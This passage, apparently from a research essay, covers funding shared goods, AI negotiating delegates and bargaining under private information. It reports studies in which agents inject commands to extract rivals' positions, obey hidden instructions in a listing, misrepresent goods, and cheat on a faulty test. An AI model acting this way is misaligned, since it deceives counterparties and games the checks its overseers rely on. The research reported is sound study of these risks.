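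Forethought replies that the bonus doesn't address the temptation to free-ride, because free-riders hope others will fund the good and the bonus pays out only when it isn't funded. If the contract needs every signature, people already have good reason to sign without the bonus, and one erratic refusal still blocks it. If it needs only 90 percent, the bonuses have to be much smaller than the contributions, or the money would be better spent on the good itself.

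The bonus also works less well when nobody knows how much each person values the good. According to the forum essay *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, if everyone values the good at between $1 and $2, the organiser can ask for just under $1 from each person and collect nearly the full amount. If valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $1, there is no such floor, and the most profitable contract succeeds about half the time. Its expected revenue is about a fifth of the square root of the number of people. A hundred people who value the good at $50 in total yield about $2, and a million people who value it at $500,000 yield about $200. Tabarrok had concluded that profit grows in proportion to the number of people, which the essay attributes to a mathematical error. Its author adds in the comments that advanced AI might do better, because it could predict what people want and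 AI agents could have code that others can read.

Quadratic funding subsidizes donations instead. In the standard version, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so a hundred people who give $1 each raise $10,000. Donors supply only $100 of this, and Forethought sees no obvious source for the other $9,900 apart from a government that taxes.

There are also general reasons to doubt that any clever design will work. *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* (Saijo and Yamato, 2009) studies funding schemes that people can choose whether to join before they start. In one example, two people have 10 and 20 units of wealth, and the scheme charges them according to how much they value the public good. If both join, the first contributes 5 and the second 6, which buys 11 units of the good. If the first stays out, he keeps all 10 units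 of his wealth and still enjoys the 6 units of the good that the second pays for, which gives him a higher utility (2.047 against 2.004). The second also prefers to stay out if the first joins.

The temptation to free-ride grows with the size of the group. With 1,000 people, the person who would contribute least stays out unless private consumption makes up less than about 0.01 percent of what they care about.

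Their most general theorem shows that if others don't give more because you joined, joining adds at most your own contribution to the total. You therefore don't gain by joining if you value a unit of private spending at least as much as a unit of the shared good. A voluntary scheme can avoid this problem only by making what others give depend on whether you give, as an assurance contract does for someone whose signature determines whether it takes effect.

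The theorems cover only schemes that run once, among people who know one another's wealth and preferences and can all produce the good themselves. Saijo and Yamato point out that the free-rider problem would go away if only the organiser could produce the good and could cancel everything unless everybody joined. They also acknowledge that people in experiments cooperated more than the theory predicts, apparently out of spite towards free-riders. However, they cite Dixit and Olson (2000), who let participants bargain freely once they had joined. The efficient outcome of that game disappeared when bargaining had even a very small cost, so lowering the cost would help only if it fell almost to zero.

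### Changing one's values to escape the bill

Superintelligent AI might make a unanimous contract workable. If it could read everyone's preferences reliably, it could identify everyone who cares about consensium and offer them a contract that takes effect only if they all sign. No one would refuse by accident, and each would know that the deal depended on their signature.

Forethought answers that people would anticipate the offer, and that someone could alter her own values beforehand so that she no longer cares about consensium. She would then predictably refuse to contribute, so the organiser would leave her out and sign up the other 999,999. By her original values she does well, because she gets her simulations and nearly all of the consensium. But everyone who cares about consensium has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, no one will sign.

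If the organiser can check the history of people's values, it could promise in advance to make the offer to everyone who ever cared about the good, and to cancel the deal if any of them refuses. If people believe this promise, they gain nothing by altering themselves. But someone who alters herself before the organiser makes the promise has the advantage, because an organiser who insists on her signature then gets nothing. Each side therefore wants to bind itself first, which creates a commitment race.

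How serious this problem is depends on how sure people are that they can drop out without making the deal collapse. The galaxy-owner gains one unit by dropping out and loses about a thousand if her exit causes a collapse. She should stay in if the chance that her exit would lead others to copy her or the organiser to cancel is more than roughly one in a thousand. Forethought's argument is strongest for huge populations in which nobody expects to be noticed. It also assumes that people can edit their values precisely, without damaging anything else they care about. But an owner who doesn't want to edit her own mind might get the same effect by handing her galaxy to an AI that has never cared about consensium.

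### Whether repetition helps

Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, where people can see who contributed earlier, and leaves open whether one of them might work. Economists have studied such games with real people for decades. Each player receives some money and chooses how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. According to the review in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), contributions usually shrink each round until they are close to zero, but they rise if players have to announce what they gave or write it on a blackboard.

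Punishment helps more. In a classic experiment by Fehr and Gächter, contributions fell over time when nobody could punish but stayed high when players could pay to take points away from one another. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recreated the experiment with four simulated participants who each received twenty credits per period. When the researchers told them to maximise their final earnings, contributions stayed near zero. An AI that faithfully serves an owner who wants only private goods will presumably free-ride too.

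*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) describes ten-round games in 134 Honduran villages, in which groups of five settled into lasting patterns of either high or low giving. So some groups sustain cooperation without a contract. But five people can tell from the size of the pool that someone is holding back, which is much harder among a million. Punishing a free-rider also requires the punisher to give something up, while everyone else benefits.

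Automatic commitments might do the punishing instead. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) considers players who use self-executing contracts to bind themselves to a rule for responding to others. A good rule invests nothing when it faces a pool of free-riders but sustains high investment among cooperators. Generous rules, which round up in the others' favour, don't discipline free-riders well. As with the assurance contract, if a rule tolerates a few defectors, everybody wants to be one of them, but if it tolerates none, a single lapse ends cooperation.

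### Taxation as the fallback

Forethought concludes that taxation is the best method known of funding shared goods. It favors spreading power widely, so that there is much to gain from pooling resources, and having one government, or a fairly small number of them, that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. This counts against worlds where individuals completely control their own resources, and against worlds of millions of independent communities that nobody can compel to contribute.

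Forethought recommends this for governments with citizens, but it also matters when rival powers divide control. Suppose five governments each rule 200,000 of the million galaxy-owners. If one government makes its own citizens switch, each citizen gives up one unit and gains 200, whatever the other four do. All five governments would therefore tax, and everyone would reach 1,000 units without any treaty. A bloc can do this alone whenever its population exceeds the ratio of private to shared value. In the example with ten billion people, blocs of two billion would be too small, and the governments would have to make a deal with one another. That contract would be far easier to reach than any discussed above, because it would need only five signatures.

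However, a majority can use taxation to make a minority pay for goods the minority doesn't care about, while the minority's own causes go unfunded. In the example of the four groups who share a hundred galaxies, the conservationists might have to help pay for settling the galaxies they want left alone. Forethought would prefer a method that lets any set of people pool their money without forcing others to contribute, and it recommends taxes only because it hasn't found one.

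Pooling shifts spending towards goods with broader appeal, but the majority may still not fund the good with the broadest appeal. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a unit of private goods at 1, a unit of benefit to his nation at 0.01 and a unit of consensium at 0.0001. Cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists raises the value of his contribution to 10 million, while cooperating with all ten billion people on consensium raises it to only 1 million, so he will vote to fund benefits to his nation.

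The prospect of taxation might also make voluntary agreement easier. In *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy*, Grüner notes that the standard pessimistic results assume anyone who rejects a scheme can prevent the good from being provided. If the fallback is instead a majority vote with equally shared costs, there may be efficient schemes that everyone prefers to the vote. The people who would lose the vote then have a reason to bargain, and the others have a reason to offer them better terms. This requires a state that can hold the vote and collect the money.

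Forethought has one proposal that needs no enforcement, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains enormous numbers of agents who decide in similar ways, my choosing consensium is evidence that they choose it too, even though we can never affect one another. I therefore can't expect to free-ride on people whose choices mirror mine. This would give even a single ruler a reason to fund shared goods, but only if the ruler accepts this reasoning and believes such agents exist.

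### When spreading power does not help

All these gains depend on people's preferences. Suppose there are 100 units of wealth, and people get diminishing returns from both private and shared spending, each measured by a square root. A single ruler would spend 50 units on the shared good. A hundred uncoordinated people with one unit each would spend about 1 unit in total, because each has so little that they put their own needs first. If they coordinated, they would spend about 99. With preferences like these, spreading power without a way to pool money is worse than leaving it with one person.

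With other preferences, even perfectly coordinated people give less to a shared good than a single ruler would, because each of them keeps some wealth. Suppose that everyone wants one unit for themselves before anything else and after that cares only about the shared good, which they value at 0.005 per unit. If there are 150 units of wealth, a ruler keeps one and gives 149. A hundred coordinated people keep one each and give 50. If they all gave up that last unit too, each would gain only 0.5 from the larger shared good, which is less than the value of keeping the unit.

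Forethought also considers people who spend a fixed share of their wealth on shared goods, regardless of how much it achieves. For them, neither coordination nor the distribution of power makes any difference. This is a problem because it resembles how people behave now. Donors very rarely give much more after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought. If galaxy-owners are like that, telling them that each dollar will be matched a million times won't persuade them to sign a contract or vote for a higher tax, and the amount that goes to shared goals will depend on how generous they already were.

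## Cheaper negotiation: what AI agents do to transaction costs

Five governments could agree to fund shared goods more easily than a million galaxy owners could, partly because fewer parties would have to negotiate. Transaction costs grow with the number of people a deal affects, and when they exceed the gains from the deal, it doesn't happen. Advocates of AI bargaining expect AI agents to cut these costs to almost nothing, and researchers have begun testing agents that haggle, buy and sell on people's behalf.

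### The Coase theorem

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase studied disputes in which one person's activity harms another. According to the Coase theorem, which economists drew from his work, the parties will reach an efficient outcome, one that leaves no Pareto improvement available, if everyone's rights are clear, bargaining costs nothing and the parties can enforce their agreements. This holds whoever has the rights at the start.

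Suppose a carpenter earns $60 by working in the evening, and the noise costs her neighbour $100 worth of sleep. Soundproofing the workshop would cost $40. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the carpenter buys the soundproofing and still earns $20. If she has a right to make noise, he pays for the soundproofing, because spending $40 avoids a loss of $100. Either way she works and he sleeps, and the law affects only who pays the $40.

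Suppose that arranging a deal would cost the neighbour $70 in time and legal fees. If the carpenter has a right to make noise, a quiet night would cost the neighbour $110, so he lies awake. If he has a right to quiet, she buys the soundproofing without needing his agreement, and he sleeps. When bargaining is expensive, the law determines whether the soundproofing gets bought as well as who pays for it. Krier notes that Coase treated costless bargaining as a theoretical benchmark, not a description of the world.

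### What an AI delegate makes cheaper

An AI delegate, an agent that acts for an owner in a market or negotiation, helps most with finding partners and negotiating. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity* that classic bargaining models assume people want to finish quickly because their time is scarce. Agents are limited by computing power instead, so they can start haggling in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027 and carry on many such negotiations at once.

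Some firms already use software this way. In 2022, Walmart adopted an automated platform to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could never have handled one by one, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) warns that a systematic error by the agent then spreads across all those contracts.

Delegates help less with enforcement. They can easily monitor whether the other side is keeping its word, but someone must still be able to do something about a breach.

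AI agents also add a transaction cost, because the owner has to explain what she wants. Shahidi and colleagues compare a house seller, who cares mainly about price and speed, with a buyer, who may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the light in the kitchen. The seller is much easier to represent. A group bargaining over galaxies would be more like the buyer if it also cared what other groups built in theirs.

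### Bargaining on one street

The personal agents in Krier's proposal learn their owners' preferences through conversation and keep updating what they have learned. Someone whose child has asthma might put a high price on diesel fumes in her street. A delivery truck's agent then decides whether to pay that price or take a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest way to hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero. For small sums, enforcement would rely mostly on payments held in escrow and public reputations, with courts as a backup.

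Negotiation costs add up when a deal involves many people, so AI agents could make more of these deals worthwhile. Suppose a café wants to host live music until midnight on Saturdays, which would earn it $500 a night, but the forty households nearby have a right to quiet. Thirty of them would accept the music for $5 each, nine for $20 each, and a family with a newborn for $100. Paying them all would take $430, leaving a gain of $70. If negotiating cost even $2 a household, the total would be $80 and the café wouldn't bother. If AI agents cut that to five cents a household, the total would be $2 and the deal would be worth making.

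The households also have a reason to exaggerate. If one household that would accept $20 asks for $80, the total rises to $490 and the café still pays. If two do it, the total is $550, which is more than the café will pay, and there is no music. Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club in which each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that members would be honest, because everyone gets the same payment and asking for too much only risks losing the deal.

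This doesn't work on the café's street. If all forty households get the same payment, it must be at least $100 to satisfy the family with the newborn, which comes to at least $4,000. That family would also set the price for everybody, so it would gain by exaggerating its loss if the café could afford more. The club works best when members have similar losses, or when someone outside it fixes the price.

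Krier offers two further remedies for people who hold out. One is a tax on whatever price a person claims. A homeowner who tries to block a development by saying his house is worth $10 million must then pay tax on $10 million. The other requires a group that vetoes a project to compensate everyone who would have benefited. Both could work in a city, but they need an authority that can force people to pay.

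For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would give each person an equal vote in the agents' negotiations, whatever their wealth. He would also give poor people vouchers for agents, much as courts provide public defenders. One reader who commented on the essay at the Cosmos Institute, its publisher, was unconvinced that people would want any of this. He wrote that much of such a world is already possible and that "humans *hate* it."

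### Crowding and hidden prices

Another reader objected that some transaction costs are useful. When a job application takes an afternoon to write, an employer can take it as a sign that the applicant is serious. Once AI can produce a tailored application in seconds, employers get thousands of them and learn little from any one. Employers can respond with AI interviewers, and applicants with better AI, but the two sides may end up no better matched.

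Shahidi and colleagues call the first part of this problem congestion. Each applicant gains by applying everywhere, but when they all do, employers have a harder time finding the right person. The remedies they discuss mostly put costs back. Social media sites might charge for each post, for example, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents for reading their pages. If these remedies spread, negotiating won't become free, because people will have to pay something to be taken seriously.

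Shahidi and colleagues suggest that firms facing capable shopping agents may also adopt more elaborate ways to obscure their prices. Price differences between shops have persisted despite the internet, which many economists expected to eliminate them by making prices easy to compare. Agents could even widen these differences by matching people so closely to the products they like that rival products no longer compete. Shahidi and colleagues consider the overall effect on welfare an open question.

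Agents could also make some better-designed markets practical. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method for matching two groups, such as students and colleges, so that no student and college would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. It requires participants to rank all their options, which is too much work for someone choosing among thousands of jobs. An agent could produce the ranking from a conversation with that person. Cheap agents are therefore more promising in markets redesigned around them than in existing markets that they enter in large numbers.

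The British research funder ARIA is trying to build some of the missing infrastructure. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) borrows the truck example from Krier and sets out to fund tools that let agents negotiate securely and check one another's promises. ARIA has given the programme £49.8 million. In the programme's Arena, which ARIA expects to open in early 2027, agents will run small businesses in a physical space and compete for prizes. Some teams will enter only to make other teams' agents break their security rules, for example by leaking private data.

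ARIA thinks work on coordination can begin even with agents that are "stupid" and "misaligned". It also worries that agents skilled in cryptography could collude against people, and that unequal access to them would worsen inequality.

### How well agents negotiate

The evidence so far comes mostly from simulations. Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT ran a competition in which 253 people from more than fifty countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair sale, a lease and a job offer. All the agents used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions.

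Agents with friendlier instructions reached more deals. They created more joint value in the lease and job negotiations and earned more for themselves, but they earned more only because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal. Among the negotiations that ended in a deal, friendly agents earned less, and domineering agents earned more but created less joint value.

The agent that captured the most value for itself slipped commands into its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position, then used that information to press for more. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst 4 percent in the competition. The best all-round agent planned carefully before negotiating and protected its plans from such attacks. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time and ranked near the top for both joint value and its own share. This supports the optimists, since the most skilled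 agent also created more joint value, but it needed a defence that a trusting agent would have lacked.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on finding trading partners as well as on bargaining. In a simulated market built at Microsoft, some agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers, and others sold for the businesses. When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best matches for each request, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, they did worse, though the better models still beat a customer who bought the cheapest matching meal without checking for amenities such as parking.

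When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they found. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business ten to thirty times the advantage of making a better offer. Some models, including GPT-4o, often sent all their payments to a business that had hidden fake instructions in its description, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never fell for such tricks.

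All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors are much more capable, so the bias towards the first offer may well disappear. But the same research shows how a small flaw shared by many agents could redirect a whole market, in this case towards whoever answers fastest.

People would also have to let the agents bargain for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three. In one game an AI adviser offered suggestions, in another an AI coach gave feedback on request, and in the third an AI delegate could act for them. The groups created significantly more joint value only when they had the delegate. The AI's proposals were better than the players' own in every game, but people who got them as advice often changed or ignored them. Only 19 percent preferred the delegate, while 44 percent preferred the adviser. Owners of galaxies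 would probably be at least as reluctant to hand over control, and they would have better reason to be.

### When one side has a better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a rare trial with real people and real goods. In December 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each an agent with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then negotiated with one another without checking back. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One agent guessed its owner's tastes correctly but bought him a snowboard he already had.

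Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, but nobody carried out the deals made in them. In two of the four versions, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one version, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

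The people with Haiku didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. The quality of the model mattered more than the owner's instructions, and telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

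Krier expects competition to protect people from bad agents, because customers will quickly abandon them. He also argues that good agents will become cheap enough for everyone, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than yours. The trial weakens the first argument, since people won't abandon a bad agent if they think it did well. The second depends on how much extra computing power improves an agent. Shahidi and colleagues think extra power may help at first, which would make the best representation expensive when the stakes are high, but they expect the returns to diminish.

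The trial was small, the participants were colleagues, and few of them had much reason to study a difference of $3. A government negotiating over a galaxy could compare several agents on the same negotiation before signing, as Anthropic did. But it would still be limited to the best AI it had, and a rival might have a better one. Both sides would gain from the deal, but most of the gain could go to the side that already had the better AI.

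### Whether delegates stay honest and loyal

An obedient agent can also cheat for its owner. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated resale markets of a hundred agents each. After thirty simulated days of trading, they put one of five models in charge of twenty of the agents for another week. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, and they did so more often when given sales targets and deadlines.

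When the researchers told the twenty agents to exploit other traders, the share of their sales in which the item was missing or in worse condition than advertised rose from 15 to 33 percent. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from goods the sellers had never had. This was partly because the market didn't reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer for it. A better platform could prevent sellers from promising the same item twice. But the agents that followed the exploitative instructions were doing what their owners wanted, so making AI more obedient wouldn't have helped the buyers.

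Other research casts doubt on whether agents obey. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and instructed them not to cheat. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had examined the cheat they saw, and in nearly all cases rejected it, 34 percent still cheated.

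Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread of cheating but did not stop it. Claude Opus 5.5, the exception in the experiments with teammates, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

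These results come from programming, not bargaining, and on a second problem none of the networked agents cheated. Still, delegates in a market constantly see what other delegates get away with. If an agent sees a rival's false listing lead to a sale, its owner's instruction to be honest may no longer be enough to keep it honest. Testing a delegate on its own before hiring it would not reveal this problem, though the result for Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that developers can train models to resist such influence.

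### What cheap talk cannot supply

Even with loyal agents and free negotiation, the café has to rely on what the households' agents tell it, and a loyal agent will bluff when that helps its owner. Private information of this kind can prevent deals even between rational parties. Negotiating also can't force the café to stop the music at midnight, and rival powers with no court above them would need promises they can check and enforce themselves.

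Negotiation also can't make the starting point fair. In Krier's example, a poor farmer sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs the cash now. A rich farmer might have demanded much more or refused. People also tend to demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the first owner of a right often keeps it, even when bargaining is cheap. AI delegates could correct for this tendency, but Krier leaves open whether we would want them to.

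The homesteaders who traded for the Milky Way ended up with six galaxies. If they had received it by luck at the start, they would have lived in the same place and kept all twenty-five. With free and perfect negotiation, they live in the Milky Way in both cases, but the nineteen-galaxy difference in what they own remains.

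## Private information and why sound deals still fail

The homesteaders and the utilitarians could easily agree on a trade for the Milky Way because each knew what the other wanted. Real negotiators know less about each other. The homesteaders' agent won't reveal that its owners would give up nearly everything they have, and the utilitarians' agent won't reveal that its owners would accept two galaxies. Economists call such facts private information because one party knows them and the other can't check them. If the agents bluff about them, they can lose a deal that both sides would have welcomed.

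### Why no procedure catches every good trade

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can entirely prevent private information from blocking sound deals. In their model, a seller has one object and there is one possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the range of values it might have for the other. If the ranges overlap, so that either might value the object more, no procedure can guarantee a sale every time the buyer does. The result assumes that both can refuse to take part and that no outsider pays them to trade.

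The proof covers every bargaining procedure because of a result called the revelation principle. For any bargaining game, however many rounds and bluffs it has, a mediator could ask both sides in confidence for their true values, work out how each would have played, and put the outcome into effect. Anyone who could gain by lying to this mediator could also have gained by playing the original game differently. So the proof only needs to consider mediators to whom nobody has a reason to lie.

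Such a mediator loses money. Say the object is worth 50 cents to the seller and 70 cents to the buyer. To get a better price, the seller would like to claim it is worth 69 and the buyer would like to claim 51. The mediator can get both to report honestly by charging the buyer only what the seller reports and paying the seller everything the buyer reports, since neither can then improve their own price by lying. But the buyer then pays 50 cents, the seller receives 70, and the mediator has to cover the 20-cent difference.

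Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $1. If every worthwhile trade happened, the two would gain about 16.7 cents on average. The subsidy needed to make this possible would cost just as much. Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure makes a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25 cents. This happens 9 times in 32, with an average gain of 50 cents, so the procedure yields about 14 cents on average, or 84 percent of the full gain. Nearly half of the worthwhile trades fail, but they are the ones with the smallest gains.

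A simple auction does this well. Both sides secretly name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. When each responds as well as possible to the other, the seller asks for two-thirds of her value plus 25 cents, and the buyer offers two-thirds of his plus about 8 cents. The seller who values the object at 50 cents asks for 58, and the buyer who values it at 70 offers 55, so they don't trade.

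Smarter negotiators would not help, because the theorem already assumes perfect ones, and they might even do worse than less sophisticated ones. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford 2015) studies the same auction with traders who think only a step or two ahead. Those who assume the other side names prices at random bid too aggressively and lose trades. Those who assume they face that sort of trader bid more gently than perfect strategists. Two of these gentler bidders together gain more than two perfect strategists would, so they would do worse if superintelligent delegates bid for them.

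The theorem is less of a problem for the largest deals. If the homesteaders certainly value the Milky Way at ten or more distant galaxies, and the utilitarians certainly value it at three or fewer, a fixed price of five always works. A fixed price also does reasonably well when the ranges overlap. In the example with values between $0 and $1, a price of 50 cents yields 12.5 cents on average, three-quarters of the full gain. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, puts the loss at no more than half the gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. According to research surveyed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, trade comes close to full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so thousands of similar galaxies could change hands with little waste. Trading the Milky Way efficiently is harder because it has one owner and perhaps one keen buyer.

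### Hidden strength and war

If they fail to agree, the seller and buyer are no worse off than before, but parties who can take things by force may end up much worse off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states ever fight when both would be better off reaching the same result without war.

Suppose the monument-builders and the utilitarians both claim the same ten galaxies. The monument-builders would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cause each side losses equal to one galaxy. War is worth five galaxies to the monument-builders (six minus one) and three to the utilitarians (four minus one). Any split that gives the monument-builders between five and seven galaxies is better for both sides than war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and it exists whenever war causes such losses, the prize is divisible and neither side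 likes gambling for its own sake.

The two sides might fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. If both expect certain victory, each will demand nine galaxies. Fearon points out that some such disagreements arise because analysts with the same information reason differently about a complicated war. Better AI could settle those, but not disagreements that arise because one side knows something the other doesn't.

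Now suppose that only the monument-builders know their own strength. Their chance of winning is either 80 percent or 40 percent, and the utilitarians think the two equally likely, so the average is still 60 percent. War is worth seven galaxies to the monument-builders if they are strong and three if they are weak. The utilitarians can make one offer. If they offer seven galaxies, the monument-builders accept either way, and the utilitarians keep three. If they offer three, weak monument-builders accept and leave them seven. Strong ones fight, and the war is worth only one galaxy to the utilitarians (a 20 percent chance of ten, minus one). The low offer is therefore worth four galaxies on average, more than the three they would keep by offering seven, so the utilitarians make it and war follows half the time. Each war destroys two galaxies in total, so the average loss from hidden strength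 is one galaxy in ten.

The utilitarians gamble because the losses from war are small compared with what they might gain. They would make the generous offer if they thought the other side was more than two-thirds likely to be strong, or if the two sides together would lose more than four galaxies in a war.

Strong monument-builders could say that they are strong, but weak ones would say the same, so the utilitarians have no reason to believe them. Fearon gives an example from July 1914. The German foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg" if Austria moved against Serbia. Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate such a move, and German leaders largely ignored him. States can make themselves more believable by doing something a weak or reluctant state would hesitate to do, such as mobilising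 troops, but such actions often make war more likely.

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, extend the Myerson–Satterthwaite approach to war and reach conclusions that hold for any bargaining procedure. They find that whether peace can be guaranteed depends on what the parties hide. If everyone knows the odds and the parties hide only how much a war would hurt them, peace is always possible. For example, if one side has a 60 percent chance of winning all ten galaxies, a split of six to four is better than war for both sides, whatever their costs. Hidden strength can make a guarantee of peace impossible. Suppose that war costs each side only half a galaxy. If a procedure never led to war, weak monument-builders would always pretend to be strong, so both kinds would have to get the same share. Strong monument-builders won't accept less than 7.5 galaxies. The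 utilitarians, who don't know which kind they face, expect 3.5 from fighting and so won't give up more than 6.5. No procedure can satisfy both without some risk of war. Fey and Ramsay add that an outside power could secure peace with a subsidy, but rivals who share the whole universe may have no outside power to turn to.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Private information is only one of Fearon's two main causes of war. The other is the inability to make binding promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both causes to a race for superintelligence and considers the second the greater danger.

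### How AI could make private facts checkable

The utilitarians need to know only whether the monument-builders are strong or weak. Fearon and Assadi both observe that states struggle to reveal such a fact without giving away others. For example, the United States might want to prove that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, but the obvious way to prove this would reveal their locations to an enemy.

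Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might help. These are cryptographic methods that let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A government could encode the positions of its submarines and prove that at least twenty would survive an attack, while keeping every position secret. But the proof would cover only the encoded data, so someone would still have to confirm that the data matched real submarines.

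An AI inspector could report whether the monument-builders are strong without revealing anything else about them. The two sides could build it together, let it examine everything the monument-builders own, allow it to report only "strong" or "weak", and then erase it. Human inspectors can't do this, because they remember what they saw and their governments can question them.

AI delegates might also let the other side inspect them. A leader's resolve is hard to demonstrate partly because current lie detectors are unreliable, as Assadi notes, but others can examine a delegate's code and records. How much they would learn depends on how well anyone can interpret neural networks. Inspection might also expose military secrets along with the delegate's intentions, because a network may not store its bargaining position separately from the other information it holds.

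*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) proposes a way round this. Each party submits a device that reveals its secrets only if the other party's device has committed to acceptable terms. Suppose an inspection of the monument-builders' army would also expose a weak point, and they would lose two galaxies if it were attacked. If strong monument-builders allowed the inspection unconditionally, the utilitarians would offer them seven galaxies and then attack the weak point, leaving them with five. They would rather fight, since they expect to get seven that way. With conditional devices, they can allow the inspection only if the utilitarians have already committed to giving them a fair share and not attacking.

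### When disclosure restores efficiency

In the example of the war over ten galaxies, checkable facts let the sides reach a deal and keep the galaxy that fighting would have destroyed. The terms of disclosure determine who gets that galaxy.

| | Strong monument-builders get | Weak monument-builders get | Utilitarians get on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength hidden | 7 (by war) | 3 | 4 |
| Strength disclosed, utilitarians then name the split | 7 | 3 | 5 |
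| Disclosure in return for a promised split at the true odds | 8 | 4 | 4 |

If the utilitarians learn the truth before making their offer, they keep the whole saving. The monument-builders then gain nothing by disclosing, so even a slight cost or risk would deter them. If the utilitarians must promise, before learning the truth, to divide the galaxies according to the true odds, the monument-builders get the whole saving. Promising 7.5 galaxies to strong monument-builders and 3.5 to weak ones would leave each side half a galaxy better off on average.

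DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that parties can make binding promises that depend on one another's promises, and show that an efficient deal is then achievable in any of three situations:

- Nobody would gain by misreporting their private information under the deal, so nobody needs to check it.
- The parties can prove their private information and choose to reveal it unprompted, or at least reveal enough that they have no reason to lie about the rest.
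- The parties can prove their private information and can make revealing it conditional on the others' promises.

In every case, the deal must also give each party at least what it could expect if it refused and the others did their best to punish it.

The second situation is more common than it sounds. If strong monument-builders can prove their strength safely and gain even a little by it, they will. The utilitarians can then infer that any who stay silent are weak. Economists call this unravelling. It fails if proof takes a lot of resources, if the utilitarians aren't sure the monument-builders can provide it, or if it exposes something like the weak point.

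Unconditional disclosure can also fail in contests where everyone pays and only one side wins. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two firms competing for a prize that each privately values somewhere between 0 and 1. Both must pay what they bid, much as both sides pay for an arms race. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, though both could, and each bids half the square of its value. A firm that values the prize at 0.8 bids 0.32. On average, the two bids add up to half of what the prize is worth to the winner. If the firms can disclose conditionally, they can agree that whichever values the prize more will win it with a token bid, and each does about twice as well on average. Without proof of the firms' values, the agreement would fail, because the loser would always claim a higher value.

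These results show only that efficient outcomes are possible. The same devices can also sustain a wasteful outcome if everyone expects it. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their model as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

### Why parties may keep their secrets anyway

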